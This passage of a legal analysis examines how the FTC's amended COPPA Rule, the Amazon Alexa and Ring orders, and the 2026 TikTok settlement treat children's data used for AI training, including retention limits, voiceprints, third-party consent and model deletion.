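In the Ring order, also from 2023, the FTC got a company owned by Amazon to agree to model deletion, so the exception in the Alexa order did not result from a general change of policy. The public documents do not explain why the terms differed. Ring's recordings were more than five years old, and models built from them may have had little commercial value by then. Alexa's speech models were part of a service that Amazon had sold on well over 100 million devices, so Amazon had far more reason to resist deletion in negotiations.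 The alleged violations also differed. In the Ring complaint, the FTC challenged the review that had produced the training data, while its Alexa complaint was mainly about keeping data too long.

Journalists could easily confuse Amazon's Alexa settlement with that of its subsidiary Ring. Meyer described Amazon as the "highest-profile target" of an FTC order to destroy algorithms, but that order was part of the Ring settlement, not the Alexa one.

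### What Amazon has changed since

The order covers any "comparable successor or replacement service" to Alexa, whatever Amazon calls it. That should include Alexa+, the generative AI version Amazon introduced in 2025.

In March 2025, Amazon removed a privacy setting that had let three Echo models process speech on the device without sending the audio to Amazon (The Washington Times, 2025). From 28 March, all recordings of requests to Echo devices went to Amazon's cloud. Amazon moved the affected customers to a setting under which it deletes the audio after processing the request. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) linked the change to Amazon's plans for generative AI. The change does not appear to conflict with the order, which governs deletion and what Amazon tells users but does not require Amazon to process speech on the device.

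Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says users can now delete transcripts and typed requests as well as audio. Its *Children's Privacy Disclosure*, updated in April 2026, says that without a parent's permission, Amazon may process a child's voice to provide certain Alexa features but will not store the recording.

With permission, Amazon uses children's personal information to "provide and improve" its products and keeps it for as long as those purposes require. Amazon's disclosure doesn't specify how many days or years that is. Amazon also listed improvement as a purpose before the settlement, and it is no easier now to say when that purpose ends.

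## What may companies now do with children's data they want for training?

Under the current COPPA Rule, a company may train its own models on children's data, but it must have collected the data lawfully, told parents how it would use it, and set a timeframe for deleting it. To pass the data to another company for AI training, it also needs separate parental consent. These terms come from amendments that the FTC published on 22 April 2025. They took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

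### A timeframe for deletion

The old retention limit made companies delete a child's data once they no longer needed it, but it set no period. The amended section 312.10 keeps that limit and also bars companies from holding the data indefinitely. A company must write a retention policy and publish it in its online notice. The policy must state why the company collects children's data, its business need for keeping the data, and a timeframe for deletion. A company can use one retention policy for all its users if the policy covers these points for children's data.

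The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, objected that stating both a purpose and a business need was redundant. The FTC replied that the two can differ. A company might collect data to let a user log in, then keep it after the user has left because it has to keep records. The distinction could matter a lot for training. "To improve speech recognition" is a purpose for collecting recordings, but it doesn't explain why a company still needs a recording it trained on two years ago.

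Other commenters wanted exceptions that would let companies keep some data indefinitely, for example to prevent fraud, preserve scores in an online game, or honour a lifetime subscription. The FTC granted none, but it accepted that a company may count the retention period from the child's last use of the service, as Amazon's order does. Even then, the company may keep an active child's old recordings only while it reasonably needs them.

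The FTC set no maximum retention period either. Keeping data for ten years is not indefinite retention, but a company would have to defend it as reasonably necessary. A policy of keeping data for as long as the company's purposes require looks harder to defend, because it gives no timeframe. Amazon's April 2026 disclosure uses similar wording, so the FTC could object unless Amazon states a period elsewhere in its notice.

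### Is improving a product a good enough reason?

In its commentary on section 312.10, the FTC takes the view that the Rule already banned indefinite retention before 2025. It supports this view with a footnote citing the Alexa complaint and those against WW, Edmodo, Microsoft and NGL. The footnote describes Amazon's alleged violation as keeping children's data indefinitely and does not mention training. All five cases settled, so they are evidence of how the FTC read the old Rule, but not of whether a court would have agreed.

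The FTC had originally proposed that companies could keep children's data only for the specific purposes for which they collected it, "and not for a secondary purpose". The Interactive Advertising Bureau asked whether improving a product would count as secondary. The FTC answered in its commentary that a company may collect data for several purposes, and that improving the service can be one of them if the company discloses it, explains its business need and sets a timeframe. By "secondary" the FTC had meant any purpose the company had not disclosed. It left the phrase about secondary purposes out of the final Rule because the phrase had caused confusion and added nothing.

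Even so, companies may keep old data only for the purposes for which they collected it, so they can't reuse it as they like. Suppose a homework app recorded children's questions only to answer them. To train a model on those recordings now, the app's owner would probably have to tell parents about the change and get new consent. If the owner no longer needed the recordings for homework help, it should already have deleted them.

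Under the retention limit, improving a product can justify keeping children's data, but only for a limited time. The Alexa complaint was less clear on this point.

### Voiceprints

The amendments also added biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information. These are physical or behavioural traits that a machine can use to recognise someone, such as fingerprints, faceprints, gait patterns and voiceprints (measurements that distinguish one person's voice from another's). The old Rule covered a recording of a child's voice, but a company that deleted the recording and kept only the voiceprint, with no name or device number attached, could have argued that it no longer held personal information.

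The FTC had proposed a much broader clause that included any "data derived from voice data". It narrowed the clause after companies objected that some of this data cannot identify anyone. But it refused to limit the clause to identifiers that a company uses to recognise people, partly because companies might then store sensitive data for future use. A voiceprint therefore counts if a company could use it to recognise a child, even if it never does.

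The same test applies to the numbers that speech software derives from a recording. If they could be used to identify the child, the company must now delete them on the same terms as the recording. If they only represent the sounds the child made, the new clause doesn't cover them, but the older catch-all clause probably does as long as the company stores them with the child's account or device number. The weights of a speech recogniser trained on thousands of children's voices aren't normally a voiceprint of any one child, so the new clause doesn't seem to change the rules for most trained models.

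### Giving data to others to train AI

The FTC's statement on AI training is in its commentary on parental consent (section 312.5) and concerns disclosure to third parties. Under that section, a company must let parents accept its own use of their child's data without also accepting disclosure to others, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. Since the amendments, a company needs separate verifiable parental consent for any disclosure that isn't integral.

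The FTC considers a disclosure integral if the company has to make it to provide what the customer asked for. Two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the FTC to state that disclosures for AI training are not integral. The FTC agreed, writing that disclosures to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral and require separate parental consent.

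This statement allows the disclosure if a parent agrees to it, and it doesn't cover a company that trains a model itself on data it already holds. The statement is also commentary, and the text of section 312.5 does not mention AI, so a judge could consider the FTC's view but might read "integral" differently.

A company can ask a parent for consent to collect a child's data and consent to disclose it at the same time, as long as the parent takes a separate action to agree to the disclosure. It may not deny the child access to the service because the parent refuses the disclosure.

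A "third party" is almost any entity other than the one that runs the service or a contractor that supports the service's internal operations. A contractor is probably a third party if it keeps recordings to improve its own models, but probably not if it only stores them for the company. It is less clear how the Rule treats a contractor that trains a model solely for the company that hired it.

### Two uses of the same recordings

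Suppose a company has an app that listens to children read aloud. In September 2026, it tells parents that it will use the recordings to correct their children's reading and to train its own speech recogniser, and that it will delete each recording after 12 months. All the parents give verifiable consent. The company records a child on 1 October 2026, trains the recogniser in February 2027, and deletes the recording by 1 October 2027. On the most natural reading of the Rule, the company has complied and can keep using the recogniser. If the child's parent had asked for deletion in January, the company would have had to leave that child's recordings out of the February training.

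If another company offers to buy the recordings to train a voice assistant, the app's owner must tell parents who would receive them and why, and ask for their separate consent. If 300 parents agree, the owner may pass on only their children's recordings, and the other 700 children can keep using the app. The owner must also take reasonable steps to check that the buyer can keep the recordings secure, and get the buyer's written assurances that it will. These requirements would probably apply even if the owner removed the children's names, because the Rule treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information in itself.

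The amended Rule also lets a company take a child's spoken request without parental consent, provided it collects no other personal information. The company may use the audio only to answer the request and must delete it immediately afterwards, so it cannot train on recordings collected under this exception.

### What the Rule leaves open

The FTC did not change the Rule's definition of "delete", and the new section 312.10 does not require companies to delete or retrain models. The reading app's maker can therefore keep its recogniser after deleting every recording used to train it, as Amazon can with Alexa's models under its order.

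It is also unclear how plainly a company must tell parents about training. The notice that asks for consent must now state how the company intends to use the child's data, but the FTC declined to require a separate explanation for each item. Many parents would not guess that "improving our services" means training a speech model on their child's voice. A company takes less legal risk if it names training in the notice.

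Section 312.7 also limits how much data a company can gather for training. A company can't make a child give more personal information than an activity reasonably requires, and the FTC says this applies even if a parent consents. The reading app can train on the stories that children read aloud anyway, but it can't make them record 50 extra sentences before unlocking the next story.

The separate consent is also weak because it applies only when a company discloses a child's personal information, and a trained model usually contains none that anyone can retrieve. The reading app's owner could train its recogniser on all 1,000 children's recordings and then license it to the buyer that 700 parents had turned down. The FTC's statement on AI training does not clearly prevent this.

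### Later cases, and TikTok

The retention charges against Edmodo, Microsoft and NGL are little evidence of what happened to any models. The Microsoft charge, for example, concerned data from children who never finished creating an account. WW and Amazon also faced retention charges, but of the two, only WW was ordered to destroy models. The only way to tell whether an order covered models is therefore to read its terms.

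The TikTok case involved far more money. The Justice Department sued TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, in 2024. According to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims*, the department alleged that TikTok had knowingly let children create accounts since 2019, and had collected and kept children's data without telling parents or getting their consent. On 21 August 2026, the department announced that the companies would pay $400 million. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that TikTok was settling without admitting wrongdoing.

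The department did not specify any action against TikTok beyond the payment, according to *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case* (Sasipornkarn, 2026), so the terms it announced did not include model deletion. That omission is striking because TikTok's main attraction is an algorithm that learns from what its users watch. TikTok would have had far more to lose from an order like Kurbo's than WW did.

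TikTok was to pay $300 million at once, and the other $100 million only if a court ended a 2019 consent decree (a stipulated order) against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. According to Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, the decree required the company to take down videos made by children under 13, and either destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it. Constantin mentions no duty to delete models, so TikTok's algorithm was probably not at issue in the argument over the decree.

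The government argued that the decree should end because TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices since 2024. A majority American-owned joint venture now ran the US service, and it told the court that it asked every user for a birth date and had systems to find children who lied. In a tentative ruling quoted in CP24's *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026), Judge George Wu wrote that without further details he could not determine that there was a "durable remedy". At a hearing on 21 September, he said that he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department asked him to, and that it had given him no information about why he should, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

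Reports differ on how much of the deal the judge refused. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that he had rejected the $400 million settlement, while Law360 described only his refusal to end the decree. Under the payment terms CP24 reported, that refusal alone would keep the last $100 million from coming due but leave the first $300 million owed. The decree's reporting and record-keeping duties run through 2029.

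### Could the government relax the Kurbo and Amazon orders?

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a review of FTC orders to change or end those that unduly burden AI innovation. The ban on Amazon training with deleted data is the kind of term reviewers might question. But courts entered both the Amazon and Kurbo orders, so the FTC and the Justice Department cannot rewrite them on their own. Judge Wu's response to the TikTok request suggests that a judge may want evidence even when the government and the company agree.

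WW would gain little if its order were relaxed now, because its deadline for destroying models passed in 2022. The change would mainly end duties such as compliance reports, which the order requires until 2032.

Amazon would gain more, because its training ban covers data it deletes in future as well as data it has already deleted. But the COPPA Rule would still require Amazon to delete a child's recordings when a parent asks, and after that Amazon could not train new models on them.
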